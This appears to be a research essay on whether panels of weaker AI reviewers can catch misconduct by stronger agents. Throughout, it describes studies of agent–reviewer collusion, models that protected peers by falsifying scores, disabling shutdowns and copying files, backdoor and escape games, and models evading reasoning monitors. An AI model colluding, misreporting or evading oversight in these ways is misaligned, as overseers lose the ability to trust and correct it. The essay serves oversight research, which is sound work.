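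How many reviewers must collude with the agent depends on how the panel combines their decisions. With three reviewers, the agent needs all of them under an "any flag" rule but only two under a majority vote. The rule makes no difference if the reviewers are copies that always decide alike.

*On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested several similar conditions on language models that set prices for competing sellers. Two models with long-term goals kept prices 22% above the competitive level. The figure fell to 10% when one of them had a short-term goal instead, and to 7% when one had less access to market data. With five sellers it was only 3%, but with three it was 36%, so adding just one seller didn't reduce collusion.

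A difference in ability didn't prevent collusion either. When a model with 32 billion parameters competed with one of 14 billion, prices were still 21% too high, because the larger model led and the smaller one followed. Sellers profit directly from collusion and reviewers may not, so the figures don't carry over to a panel. But they are a reason not to assume that unequal ability will stop a weak reviewer and a strong agent from cooperating.

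Using different models is also a weaker safeguard than Drexler's word "diversity" suggests. Cahyono replaced one agent in each colluding pair with a new agent running a different model and kept the reward in place. In 69 of 90 runs, the pair went back to accepting unseen work within five rounds. But these agents had the same goal, and Drexler's examples of diversity include opposed goals.

### Yudkowsky's reply

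Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that superintelligent AI could destroy humanity, replied to Drexler in an online discussion. He described twenty systems, all much smarter than people, that would do better by cooperating with each other than by betraying each other. He thinks it is hubris to expect that people could get them to choose betrayal. The systems could cooperate even if their goals differed, he argued, as long as those goals weren't exact opposites. Each could predict how the others reason and cooperate with those likely to cooperate in return. People couldn't join the coalition because they couldn't predict the systems well enough.

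Drexler answered that dismissing a promising approach would take something like a theorem. Yudkowsky didn't expect a formal proof, and he accepted that fairly weak systems might be kept from cooperating, but he asked how those systems could stop stronger ones from destroying the world a few months later. Drexler replied that systems with limited time and resources for each task could still excel at engineering, planning and testing defences, and could help build those defences before stronger systems arrived. He also objected to treating every capable system as a mind with aims of its own. A language model trained to predict text can be very capable without pursuing anything. Developers have since turned such models into agents that work on long tasks, so this objection now applies better to a reviewer that answers one question at a time than to the agent under review.

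Yudkowsky and Nate Soares extend the case against adding more AIs in *What if we made AIs debate, compete with, or oversee each other?*, an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They imagine a few children governing a city of sociopaths split into warring factions, using a chest of treasure to reward anyone who informs on a plot. This works only until the sociopaths can take the chest. Yudkowsky and Soares also ask whether the monitoring AIs would be smart enough to understand every trick yet dumb enough not to betray people themselves. Even if a monitor caught an AI cheating, the developers would still have to know what to do next.

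A simple model shows where the two sides disagree. Let s be the chance that a conspiracy holds if a reviewer joins it, b the reviewer's gain if it succeeds, c the cost if somebody exposes it, and r the reward for reporting it. Joining pays if

s b − (1 − s) c > r

If b and c are both 10 and r is 1, joining is worthwhile only when s, the chance that the conspiracy holds, is above 55%. If b is 1,000, with c and r unchanged, s only has to be just over 1%. Drexler's conditions reduce s. Yudkowsky replies that very intelligent systems could keep s high by predicting each other. In Yudkowsky and Soares's story, b is enormous because AIs that help people build an aligned superintelligence would lose their last chance to take the world's resources for themselves.

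### Which premises hold for weaker reviewers?

Yudkowsky's argument is much less persuasive for small reviewers than for superintelligent ones. A reviewer that starts each case with no memory can't be repaid later for a favour, and a model without lasting aims would gain nothing from repayment, so b may be close to zero. A weak reviewer also can't predict a much stronger agent well, which makes an unspoken bargain between them harder to reach.

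The agent, however, may be able to predict how a reviewer will respond, and could then write a justification the reviewer will accept without needing its cooperation. The result for the panel is the same as with collusion, but Drexler's conditions offer less protection, because several reviewers can believe the same story without conspiring. METR saw something like this in the Hugging Face investigation, where AI readers often accepted the agent's point of view.

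Yudkowsky raised another concern that does apply to weak reviewers. He thought a set of AIs that look for each other's deceptions would be less safe than a system that works on a narrow engineering problem and never thinks about minds, because the AIs looking for deception must learn to think about it. Any reviewer that looks for subtle sabotage must learn this too. Narrow detectors avoid most of this risk. For example, a program like Advani's, which counts words in an agent's closing message, can't plan anything.

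### Models that protected a peer

*Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* (Potter and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models would protect another AI without being asked. Eight models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, were given jobs at a fictional company. Each had to assess another model's work or manage the files that contained it, and doing the job properly would lead to the other model's shutdown. All eight sometimes acted to prevent this. They misreported the peer's performance, disabled the shutdown, copied the peer's files to another server, or behaved properly only when they expected monitoring.

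*Peer Preservation in LLMs* (2026), an independent replication, describes the scenarios closest to a review. In one, the model marked 20 of the peer's answers, which the researchers had designed to fail, against a benchmark. In another, it graded a year of financial results that deserved the lowest grade, which would trigger the peer's shutdown. The models also saw a record of how well they and the peer had worked together, with a trust score of 9.5, 5.2 or 2.1 out of 10. They protected trusted peers more, but gave some protection even to uncooperative ones.

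*AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reports results from an earlier version with seven models. Gemini 3 Flash disabled the shutdown of a trusted peer in 99.7% of trials, and Gemini 3 Pro copied a peer's files in up to 97%. Gemini 3 Pro also invented technical reasons for marking wrong answers as correct, so that the peer would score above the shutdown threshold. Claude Haiku 4.5 usually refused the task openly, called the shutdown unethical and asked for an appeals process. An open refusal is far less dangerous than a false score, as long as the panel doesn't count the refusal as approval.

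The two highest rates are for disabling shutdowns and copying files, so they don't indicate how often a reviewer would falsify a score. The peer was also failing at its job, not doing anything dangerous, and a model that inflates a peer's score might still report a peer for stealing credentials. The peer never asked for help or offered anything in return, so the behavior was closer to leniency than to collusion.

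The replication tested five of the models and confirmed the direction of most results, but not their size. Its rates for Gemini 3 Flash differed from the published ones by more than 20 percentage points, and when Potter and colleagues reran that model, their results had changed too. The replication also replaced the peer with a human employee who would lose their job after a low score. The four models tested this way did not protect the AI significantly more or less than the human. According to *The AI kill switch just got harder to find* (Rogelberg, 2026), the original researchers had suggested that models protect their peers out of either a general aversion to harming others or "AI solidarity". The human comparison fits the first explanation better.

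Not every model behaves this way. Rundong Yang, in *From Self-Preservation to Peer-Preservation*, put four models in similar situations. Some overrode the shutdown, some refused the task, and some complied fully. Weaker models weren't necessarily safer. In the replication, smaller Qwen3.5 models tended to protect peers more than larger ones, although the trend was uneven. It doesn't establish why, and some small models may have acted without intending to protect their peers.

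These tests suggest a simple precaution, which is not to tell reviewers what will happen to the agent if they flag it. They also suggest a way to check for the problem, which is to have a reviewer score the same work twice, once after being told that a shutdown is at stake and once without being told. If the reviewer gives a higher score when told about the shutdown, the developer has found a bias, even if its cause is unknown.

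### Detectors that read the instruction

Some researchers have tried to detect collusion by probing models' internal activity, and their probes appeared nearly perfect, with AUROCs close to 1. But *What Do Collusion Probes Read?* (Mohsin and Rahman, November 2026) showed that such tests mostly measured whether a model had been told to collude, not whether it chose to. In the earlier tests, every colluder had been told to collude and no honest model had, so a probe could succeed by recognising the instruction.

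In Mohsin and Rahman's main experiment, committees of three to eight copies of one model discussed a decision for four rounds and then voted. Some members had secret instructions to steer the group toward an option that the evidence didn't support. In a second experiment, a review board discussed flawed code changes, and the colluders tried to get them approved. Mohsin and Rahman added members who received the same instructions, along with a note saying that they had decided to refuse.

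A published probe did not separate colluders from refusers, with an AUROC of 0.46. Another detector, which Mohsin and Rahman rebuilt from its description, flagged 88% of the colluders and 85% of the refusers. They then trained a probe with refusers among the innocent examples, and it separated the two groups perfectly. But when they removed the instruction and the private messages from the model's context, the AUROC fell from 1.00 to 0.61, and from 1.00 to 0.75 in the code-review experiment.

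Earlier tests had also made the detectors look better than they were by running them after the vote. At that point, a rule that flagged any committee with a vote for the colluders' option reached an AUROC of 0.99. The rule could not work before the vote, when a warning would have been useful, because there were no votes to check.

The models' internal activity contains some information about whether they chose to collude. When Mohsin and Rahman gave members the same instruction and let each decide whether to follow it, 1,802 joined and 560 refused. A probe trained on these choices separated colluders from refusers with an AUROC of 0.73 after the instruction was gone. The best version caught 45% of collusion attempts at a false alarm rate of 1%, so it is useful as one signal among several but misses too many attempts to rely on alone.

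Reading the discussion was not a good substitute. In 57% of the attempts, no colluder argued for the target option in public before the vote, and a classifier that knew every member's public position caught only 5% of attempts at the same false alarm rate. The result was the opposite in Shi and colleagues' game, where the agents colluded without instruction. The probe did no better than guessing, while a simple word-counting classifier reached 0.89, because the agents openly discussed what they were doing. A developer would therefore need both kinds of detector, and should ask whether the maker of each has tested it on models that were told to collude and refused.

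### Remedies from human institutions

Idowu and colleagues propose adapting measures against cartels and corrupt officials, including penalties, rewards for informers, audits and separation of duties. Their paper is mainly a set of designs. Cahyono provides some evidence by saving the history of each colluding pair and continuing it under different conditions. The table gives the share of later rounds in which both agents accepted unseen work.

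| Change | GPT-6-Luna | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, reward continues | 83% | 100% | 100% |
| Reward stops and agents are told | 56% | 100% | 97% |
| Penalty without explanation | 66% | 100% | 98% |
| Penalty with a message naming the violation | 19% | 82% | 86% |
| One agent replaced, reward continues | 33% | 79% | 49% |
| Both memories wiped, reward continues | 12% | 79% | 16% |
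| Both memories wiped, reward stops | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Penalties reduced collusion surprisingly little. Idowu and colleagues cite a study in which a penalty nearly eliminated collusion among pricing programs, but those programs adjusted themselves after every reward. A language model in use only reads that its score has gone down. Penalties and rewards probably belong in training, where Luo and colleagues' scheme worked well.

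Separation has better support. Human institutions use it to keep inspectors apart from the people they inspect. For AI, Idowu and colleagues recommend that the team that trains an agent not also set the thresholds for detecting collusion. Reviewers can also judge without seeing each other's verdicts and start each case with no memory of earlier ones. In Cahyono's experiment, wiping both agents' memories ended the collusion in every pair once the reward had stopped, but collusion could form again while the reward continued. Wiping only part of the memory usually failed. Replacing one agent, as a rotation might, only partly worked. With the reward stopped, the newcomers always rejected unseen work, but their old partners still accepted it in 56% to 99% of their verdicts. The newcomer's rejection would be enough to flag the work under an "any flag" rule, but two old reviewers could overrule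 it in a majority vote.

Rewards for reporting work well against human cartels. The truck maker MAN avoided a fine of about 1.2 billion euros by revealing a cartel to the European Commission. The threat that somebody else will confess first can break up a conspiracy or stop it from forming. But this works only if the members know they are conspiring, and a reviewer that is merely lenient has nothing to confess. Rewards can also produce false reports. If collusion is rare, a reviewer that reported collusion in every case could earn most of its rewards from false reports that somebody wrongly confirmed. This is a realistic danger in training, since Rosu and Wang's auditor learned to manufacture alarming findings.

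A developer can audit the reviewers without relying on a confession by planting work with a known fault and checking whether they flag it. If a reviewer lets through 5% of such work, 59 planted cases give a 95% chance of catching it at least once. The planted cases have to look like ordinary work, because some of the models Potter and colleagues tested graded honestly only when they expected monitoring.

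An audit also has to take place under ordinary working conditions. When Cahyono told colluding agents that they could now send complete logs, and planted faulty work, they accepted only 2 of 135 faulty pieces. Allowing complete logs worked well as a remedy because it removed the agents' reason for waiving the rule. But the result would have been misleading as an audit, because the same agents had been approving work without the log shortly before.

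Planted cases can also help identify which problem a panel has. The developer could give the same faulty work to a reviewer that has had no contact with the agent and doesn't know whose work it is. If that reviewer also approves it, the likely cause is leniency or a lack of skill, and stricter separation won't help. If only reviewers that have exchanged messages with the agent approve it, the developer should suspect that the agent reached an agreement with them or persuaded them, and read those messages. If reviewers with no such contact approve it only when they know which agent did the work, tacit cooperation or protection of a peer becomes more likely, and the developer should first try hiding the agent's identity.

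## Do weaker reviewers keep up as the agent grows stronger?

A reviewer that has had no contact with the agent and still approves planted faults may not understand the work. This becomes more likely if the developer upgrades the agent but keeps the old reviewers because people trust them. How much it matters depends on how fast the agent improves at its task and how fast the reviewers improve at reviewing, and general ability is only a rough guide to either.

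### A rating for each side

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, treat oversight as a game between a Guard, which tries to catch misconduct, and a Houdini, which tries to get away with it. They borrow the Elo rating system from chess. Each model gets one rating as Guard and another as Houdini, fitted to the results of games between all pairs of models. If the two opponents have ratings G and H, the Guard wins with probability

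1 / (1 + 10^((H − G) / 400))

Two sides with equal ratings each have a 50% chance of winning. A Guard rated 200 points below its opponent wins 24% of games, one 400 points below wins about 9%, and one 800 points below wins 1%.

These ratings measure skill at one particular game. For general ability, Engels and colleagues use the ratings of Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots' answers. A 400-point gap in general ability can correspond to a much larger or smaller gap in a given game, depending on how much general ability helps there. They expect the relationship to have two plateaus. Below some level of general ability, a model can't play the game at all, like a toddler at chess. Above some higher level, more ability makes no difference, because two perfect players of noughts and crosses always draw. Between the plateaus, the game rating rises in a straight line:

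game rating = lowest rating + slope × (general rating − lower threshold)

With a slope of 0.5, a model that gains 400 points of general ability gains only 200 in the game. Engels and colleagues checked the curve on a simple counting game, for which language models wrote programs that played each other. The ratings roughly followed the curve and levelled off once models had found the perfect strategy.

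Once a reviewer reaches the upper plateau, being less capable than the agent doesn't make it a worse reviewer. Weak reviewers can probably reach it when checking whether a promised refund is recorded in a database, but probably not when judging whether a long series of edits hides sabotage.

### Four games with different slopes

Engels and colleagues then tested up to 14 models on four games that resemble oversight more closely.

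| Game | The Guard's task | As general ability rises, Guards | As general ability rises, Houdinis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Five villagers discuss and vote to find one hidden enemy | Improve quickly | Improve more slowly |
| Debate | Judge which of two debaters has the right answer | Improve | Barely change |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a hidden fault in a program | Barely improve | Improve quickly |
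| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a simulated company | Improve | Barely change |

Three of the four games favour oversight as both sides improve. But in Wargames another language model narrated the story and decided whether the AI had escaped, so the game mainly tests who writes the more convincing plan. In debate, the pattern held on three sets of questions, while on a fourth neither side improved much.

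Backdoor Code is the closest to a review panel, and it has the worst slopes. The Guard worked as a small panel, with each verdict decided by a majority vote over five independent judgments by the same model. To win, a Houdini had to write a backdoor that left the program passing its normal tests, produced a wrong output on a chosen input and escaped the Guard's notice. Stronger Houdinis did better because they were better at writing backdoors that worked, but their working backdoors were no harder to spot. Current agents seldom fail to write working code, so they probably have little left to gain this way. Any further advantage would have to come from subtler backdoors, which the stronger models in this test did not write.

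Engels and colleagues conclude that designers should look for forms of oversight in which the Guard has the advantage over an equally able Houdini and gains more from extra ability than the Houdini does.

### Chains of overseers

If a new agent is too much stronger than the trusted reviewer, a developer could try to work up to it in smaller steps. A trusted model oversees one that is slightly stronger. If that succeeds, the stronger model oversees the next, and so on. Engels and colleagues call this nested scalable oversight.

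Every link has to hold, so the chance that the whole chain holds is the product of the chances for each link. For four links that each hold 90% of the time, that is 0.9⁴, or 66%. Shorter steps make each link more likely to hold but require more links, and whether this is worthwhile depends on which side has the advantage in the game. The table applies the formula to an 800-point gap in general ability, with slopes of 1 for both sides.

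| Links in the chain | General gap per link | Success if Guards lead by 400 points at equal ability | Success if neither side leads |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 800 | 9% | 1% |
| 2 | 400 | 25% | 0.8% |
| 4 | 200 | 33% | 0.3% |
| 8 | 100 | 27% | under 0.1% |

Four links nearly quadruple the chance of success when the Guard has a built-in advantage, but each extra link lowers that chance when it has none. Chains can therefore help only when reviewers already have an advantage.

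For a 400-point gap in general ability, and with the best number of links for each game, Engels and colleagues estimate a success rate of 51.7% in debate, 13.5% in Mafia, 10.0% in Backdoor Code and 9.4% in Wargames. The debate figure is much less impressive than it looks, because a judge who picked a side at random would be right half the time. (The 9.4% is close to the 9% calculated earlier only by coincidence, since that calculation concerned a gap in the game's own rating.)

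These percentages are extrapolations and should not be read as forecasts. The tested models' general ratings ranged from 1103 to 1377, so a 400-point gap is wider than the whole range, and the estimates assume that the straight lines continue beyond that range without reaching a plateau. The experiments took place in early 2025, and the strongest model was a version of GPT-4o. The Houdinis misbehaved because the researchers told them to. The chain also assumes that a model becomes trustworthy once its overseer has won. But catching an agent's backdoor doesn't make the agent honest, and the developer would still have to retrain it and check whether the retraining had worked before using it as an overseer.

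The multiplication is more reliable than the estimates used in it. It also applies over time if developers have to repeat the process for each new generation of models. If each generation carries a 10% risk of permanent failure, the chance of having avoided failure drops below one half at the seventh generation.

### Critics that cannot solve the problem

Reviewers may have an advantage because checking an answer can be easier than finding it. Finding the two prime factors of a very large number can take enormous computing power, but checking a proposed pair takes one multiplication. A reviewer that can't check the whole answer might still help by pointing out a condition the agent forgot.

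*Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested this second possibility. A strong model answered a question, a weaker model criticised the answer, and the strong model revised it. On 60 competition mathematics problems, the weak model alone solved 40% and the strong model alone solved 71.7%. After revising, the strong model solved 75%, a gain of two problems. On a test of following instructions, with different models, the score rose from 61.6% to 72.1%, and on difficult science questions from 50.5% to 52.0%.

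Some of this gain may come from revising rather than from the criticism. Jin and colleagues did not test a strong model that revised its answer without a critique. They did reuse critiques that had previously turned a correct answer into a wrong one, where such critiques existed. On the instruction test, at least one of 16 unrevised answers was right 78% of the time. With revision, the figure was 91% for ordinary critiques and 88% for harmful ones, so most of the gain remained with harmful critiques. On the science questions, harmful critiques eliminated the gain, which is better evidence that the content of a critique matters.

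Jin and colleagues also used the critiques to train the strong model. Its average score on the instruction test rose from 61.6% to a peak of 68.7%. On science questions it rose from 38.2% to 42.7%, then fell to 39.3% by the end of training. However, they kept a critique for training only if the revised answer was correct, and they needed an answer key to check. Without a key, a developer would have to find another way to discard misleading critiques.

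This evidence also concerns an agent that wants to improve its answer. A vague comment such as "check the boundary cases" helps a cooperative agent, which can work out what is wrong. But if an agent has hidden a fault on purpose and replies that the boundary cases are fine, the comment gives a person very little reason to stop it.

### Debate before a weaker judge

In debate, the strong model supplies the criticism itself. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on hard mathematics problems. The smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite judged each answer, and its verdict was the only reward for solving the problem. In one version, the judge saw only the answer. In the debate version, the stronger model also learned to play a critic, which earned more when the judge rejected the answer.

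Without the critic, the model soon learned to convince the judge with wrong answers. Its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell, and the judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500. With the critic, the judge's verdicts kept roughly their original accuracy for much longer, and the model's accuracy held up.

| Training method | Peak accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
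| Judge and critic | 74.7% |
| Answer key | 77.3% |

Debate closed 45% of the gap between the judge alone and the answer key. The gain at the peak is only about two points, but accuracy stayed near the peak. This is more useful than the gain because a developer without an answer key can't tell when accuracy has started to fall, and so wouldn't know when to stop training.

Kenton and colleagues then weakened the judge by switching off its reasoning and limiting its reply to fewer than 50 words, and it became unreliable sooner. When the model could answer its critic before the verdict, the weakened judge was nearly as accurate as the normal judge had been with one round of criticism. This is some of the best evidence that a better procedure can make up for a weaker reviewer. But the extra arguments came from the stronger model, and in preliminary experiments fixed outside critics did no better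 than the judge alone. A panel of fixed, weaker reviewers is more like those outside critics than like the critic that trained alongside the agent.

The result also required careful tuning. Before Kenton and colleagues limited the critic to 150 words, its messages grew much longer and it won almost every debate. They think this kind of failure is the default unless the rules restrict the players. Similar experiments by Wells and colleagues (2026), which they discuss, also raised accuracy, but the critic learned to win with spurious objections. Kenton and colleagues attribute the difference partly to those experiments using easier problems, which the model could mostly solve from the start.

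The difference in ability was also small. Flash Lite could solve 67% of the problems, and the model it judged never solved much more than 75%. And these problems have definite answers, so an honest critic can point to a wrong step. Kenton and colleagues warn that it may be harder to tell persuasive arguments from sound ones when correctness is a matter of judgment, as it often is when reviewing an agent's actions.

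### Learning from weak labels

Researchers had earlier hoped that a strong model could learn the right behaviour from a weak teacher's imperfect labels. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023) reported that strong models trained this way could outperform their supervisors. Goel and colleagues say it seems paradoxical that a model that is right 60% of the time could learn from one that is right 70% of the time and end up at 75%. Their explanation is that each model knows things the other doesn't, so the labels add to the student's knowledge instead of replacing it.

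In 2024, *Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Scalable Oversight and Ensemble Learning* extended the idea to groups of weak supervisors. The limit on effective votes applies to the supervisors' labels just as it does to reviewers' verdicts.

Later theoretical results that Jin and colleagues cite link how much a student improves on its weaker teacher to how much it disagrees with the teacher's labels. To be right 5 percentage points more often than its teacher, a student has to reject at least 5% of the teacher's labels. But without an answer key, nobody can tell whether a disagreement is a correction or a new mistake.

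*The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) treats weak-to-strong generalization as drawing out knowledge the strong model already has. Its mathematical analysis covers simple networks and leaves the much deeper networks behind language models to future work. It is also an open question whether the strong model keeps its abilities on tasks the weak labels don't cover.

*Super(ficial)-alignment* (Wenkai Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports a more worrying result. As Jin and colleagues summarise it, strong models behaved well on prompts that the weak supervisor knew about but remained misaligned on others. If that holds for agents, a weak panel's approval would be least informative about work the panel doesn't understand.

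A developer could also train a strong reviewer on the weak panel's verdicts. That reviewer might outperform the panel, but because it would be a strong model, the developer would have to establish whether it could be trusted.

### Reviewers that go out of date

A reviewer can become less accurate when the agent changes, even if the reviewer stays the same. Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, trained judges to pick the correct one of two answers from the same model. The training answers came from older models that solved 17% to 26% of a set of hard mathematics problems. When the judges assessed answers from newer models, which solved 42% to 50%, their accuracy fell by 0.9 to 6.2 percentage points across all nine combinations of judge and training method.

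Part of the fall may come from harder problems, because each comparison needed a problem that the model solved on some attempts but not others. But outdated training data also contributed. On the same newer answers, judges trained on the newer models' work did better in all nine combinations, by 0.3 to 7.6 points. For two of the three judges tested, updating an existing judge with newer examples worked almost as well as training a new one.

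These losses are modest, and a developer can reduce them by retraining the panel with each new agent. But Singh and colleagues had correct answers to train on. Such answers become scarce as agents take on work that people can't check, which is also when the reviewers most need them.

### Judges that know less than the model they judge

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, show how a judge that is less accurate than the models it scores can be misleading. Suppose a judge answers 80 of 100 two-option questions correctly. Model A gets those 80 and 5 others right, and model B gets the same 80 and 15 others right. If the judge marks an answer correct whenever it matches its own, A scores 95, because A shares 15 of the judge's mistakes. B shares 5 of them and scores 85. The judge therefore ranks A above B, although B answered 10 more questions correctly.

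A developer can correct such bias by having experts check a random sample of cases and measuring how far the judge's verdicts depart from theirs. Dorner and colleagues calculate how much expert work the judge can then save. If ρ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the truth, the expert sample becomes more valuable by a factor of at most

1 / (1 − ρ²)

They prove that ρ² can't exceed one half if the judge's verdicts are right no more often than the model's answers, so the factor is at most 2. With 500 expert-checked cases, even unlimited verdicts from the judge can help no more than another 500 expert-checked cases would. In their experiments the factor was often smaller, and it exceeded 2 mainly when strong models judged much weaker ones.

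The theorem applies to any source of verdicts as a judge, including a majority vote. A panel avoids the limit only if its combined verdict is more accurate than the agent, so adding members helps to the extent that it makes the combined verdict more accurate.

This condition is hard to meet when misconduct is rare. The reviewer in the earlier example detects 90% of bad actions and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones, so it errs on about 1% of all actions. If only one action in a thousand is bad, the reviewer makes about ten errors for every bad action. The correlation between its verdicts and the truth is then only about 0.27, and 1,000 expert checks with its help are about as informative as 1,080 without it. This matters when a developer uses reviewers to estimate how common misconduct is, because the estimate depends on error rates that the developer must first measure on labelled cases.

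The limit applies when experts check a random sample, but they can often do better by concentrating on the cases the reviewer flags. It doesn't apply where judging the work is much easier than doing it, or where there is enough data to train a specialised judge. It also concerns estimates of an average, so a reviewer that saves little work in measuring an agent's overall failure rate may still catch an individual theft of credentials.

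### When the evidence gets worse

Reviewers depend on what they can see as well as on how their abilities compare with the agent's. Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues (2026) examined this for the UK's AI Security Institute in *Loss of Oversight*. They interviewed 25 experts from AI developers, government, charities and universities, reviewed the literature, and found more than twenty ways in which oversight could degrade. Their central finding is that the conditions current oversight depends on are likely to erode unless somebody intervenes.

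The agent's chain of thought is currently the most informative evidence, and reviewers would lose it if developers adopted systems that reason inside their internal state instead of in text. Agents might also store memories in a form that people can't read. They might keep learning while in use, so that the agent under review is no longer exactly the one that passed its tests. Models are already getting better at recognising tests and changing their behaviour, which makes a reviewer's measured detection rate less trustworthy.

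Adding more reviewers would not restore any of this evidence. Experts disagreed about whether watching and restricting actions would be enough to prevent harm. Tools that read internal activity might replace some of the lost evidence, but Taylor and colleagues judge that they are not yet mature enough.

UK AISI's summary, *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, says that existing oversight techniques largely work well for today's systems, and the report does not find that oversight has already failed. The report's interviews and ratings are judgments rather than measurements, and they concern the period before AI fully automates AI research. But Taylor (2026), in a personal introduction to *Loss of Oversight*, considers growing capability the dominant problem, because more capable models are better at subverting oversight and do work that people find harder to understand. OpenAI's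 November 2026 system card, as quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol: The System Card*, contains a sign of this, since the newer model was better in some tests at evading monitors that read its reasoning.

### Can more reviewers make up for less ability?

Engels and colleagues' formula gives a rough estimate of how many reviewers are needed. Suppose that winning the game means catching a bad action, and that the panel flags an action if any reviewer does. Suppose also that the reviewers err independently and that each wrongly flags 1% of harmless actions.

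| Reviewer's deficit in the game | Bad actions one reviewer catches | Reviewers needed to catch 90% | Panel's false alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 50% | 4 | 4% |
| 200 points | 24% | 9 | 9% |
| 400 points | 9% | 25 | 22% |
| 800 points | 1% | 232 | 90% |

Extra reviewers can make up for a moderate deficit, but the number needed rises as the deficit grows. At a deficit of 800 points, adding reviewers doesn't help. Each reviewer flags about 1% of bad actions and about 1% of harmless ones, so its flags can't distinguish the two, even when combined with those of 231 others.

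It is also optimistic to assume that reviewers err independently. If they all succeed or fail together in a fifth of cases, as in Sunkaraneni and colleagues' model, then at a deficit of 400 points a panel of any size would catch at most 82% of bad actions. Shared blind spots probably matter more as the gap widens, since the faults that are hardest to understand are likely to be hard for every weak reviewer. Replacing the whole panel with more skilled models improves each reviewer, but skilled reviewers agree more, so having several adds less.

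The more promising ways to offset the gap between reviewer and agent change the reviewer's task. Kale and colleagues found that a better way of reading long records allowed weaker models to monitor stronger agents. In a study by Kenton and colleagues, an extra round of debate helped a weakened judge. Like these changes, running a test or sending a suspicious case to a stronger model can help by adding information or ability that the panel lacks and can't get from more votes on the same evidence.

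### An experiment that could decide it

Engels and colleagues varied the ability of both the reviewers and the agent but kept the number of judgments fixed, while most studies of panels vary the reviewers but not the agent. A decisive experiment would vary the agent's ability, the reviewers' ability and the size of the panel separately. It would compare mixed panels with copies of one model and with a single stronger reviewer, all at the same total cost and false alarm rate.

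Much of this experiment would take few resources. Researchers could record agents of several abilities doing the same tasks, some with a known harmful aim, have every reviewer score every record once, and then assemble panels of any size from the saved scores. They would have to count separately how often each agent succeeded in doing harm and how often the reviewers noticed, since Backdoor Code showed how easily an improvement in one can be mistaken for an improvement in the other. Testing agents that know about the review or train against it would require new runs.

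Experiments should measure how the panel's advantage over a single reviewer changes as the agent gets stronger. Suppose a single reviewer catches 80% of bad actions by an agent of similar ability, 50% by a stronger agent and 20% by a much stronger one. If a panel of nine catches 95%, 80% and 50%, it does about as well against each stronger agent as a single reviewer does against the next weaker one, so a developer could keep using trusted reviewers for one more generation of agents. If the panel catches 95%, 60% and 20%, it helps most against the agent of similar ability, where a single reviewer is already nearly enough, and doesn't help at all against the strongest agent.
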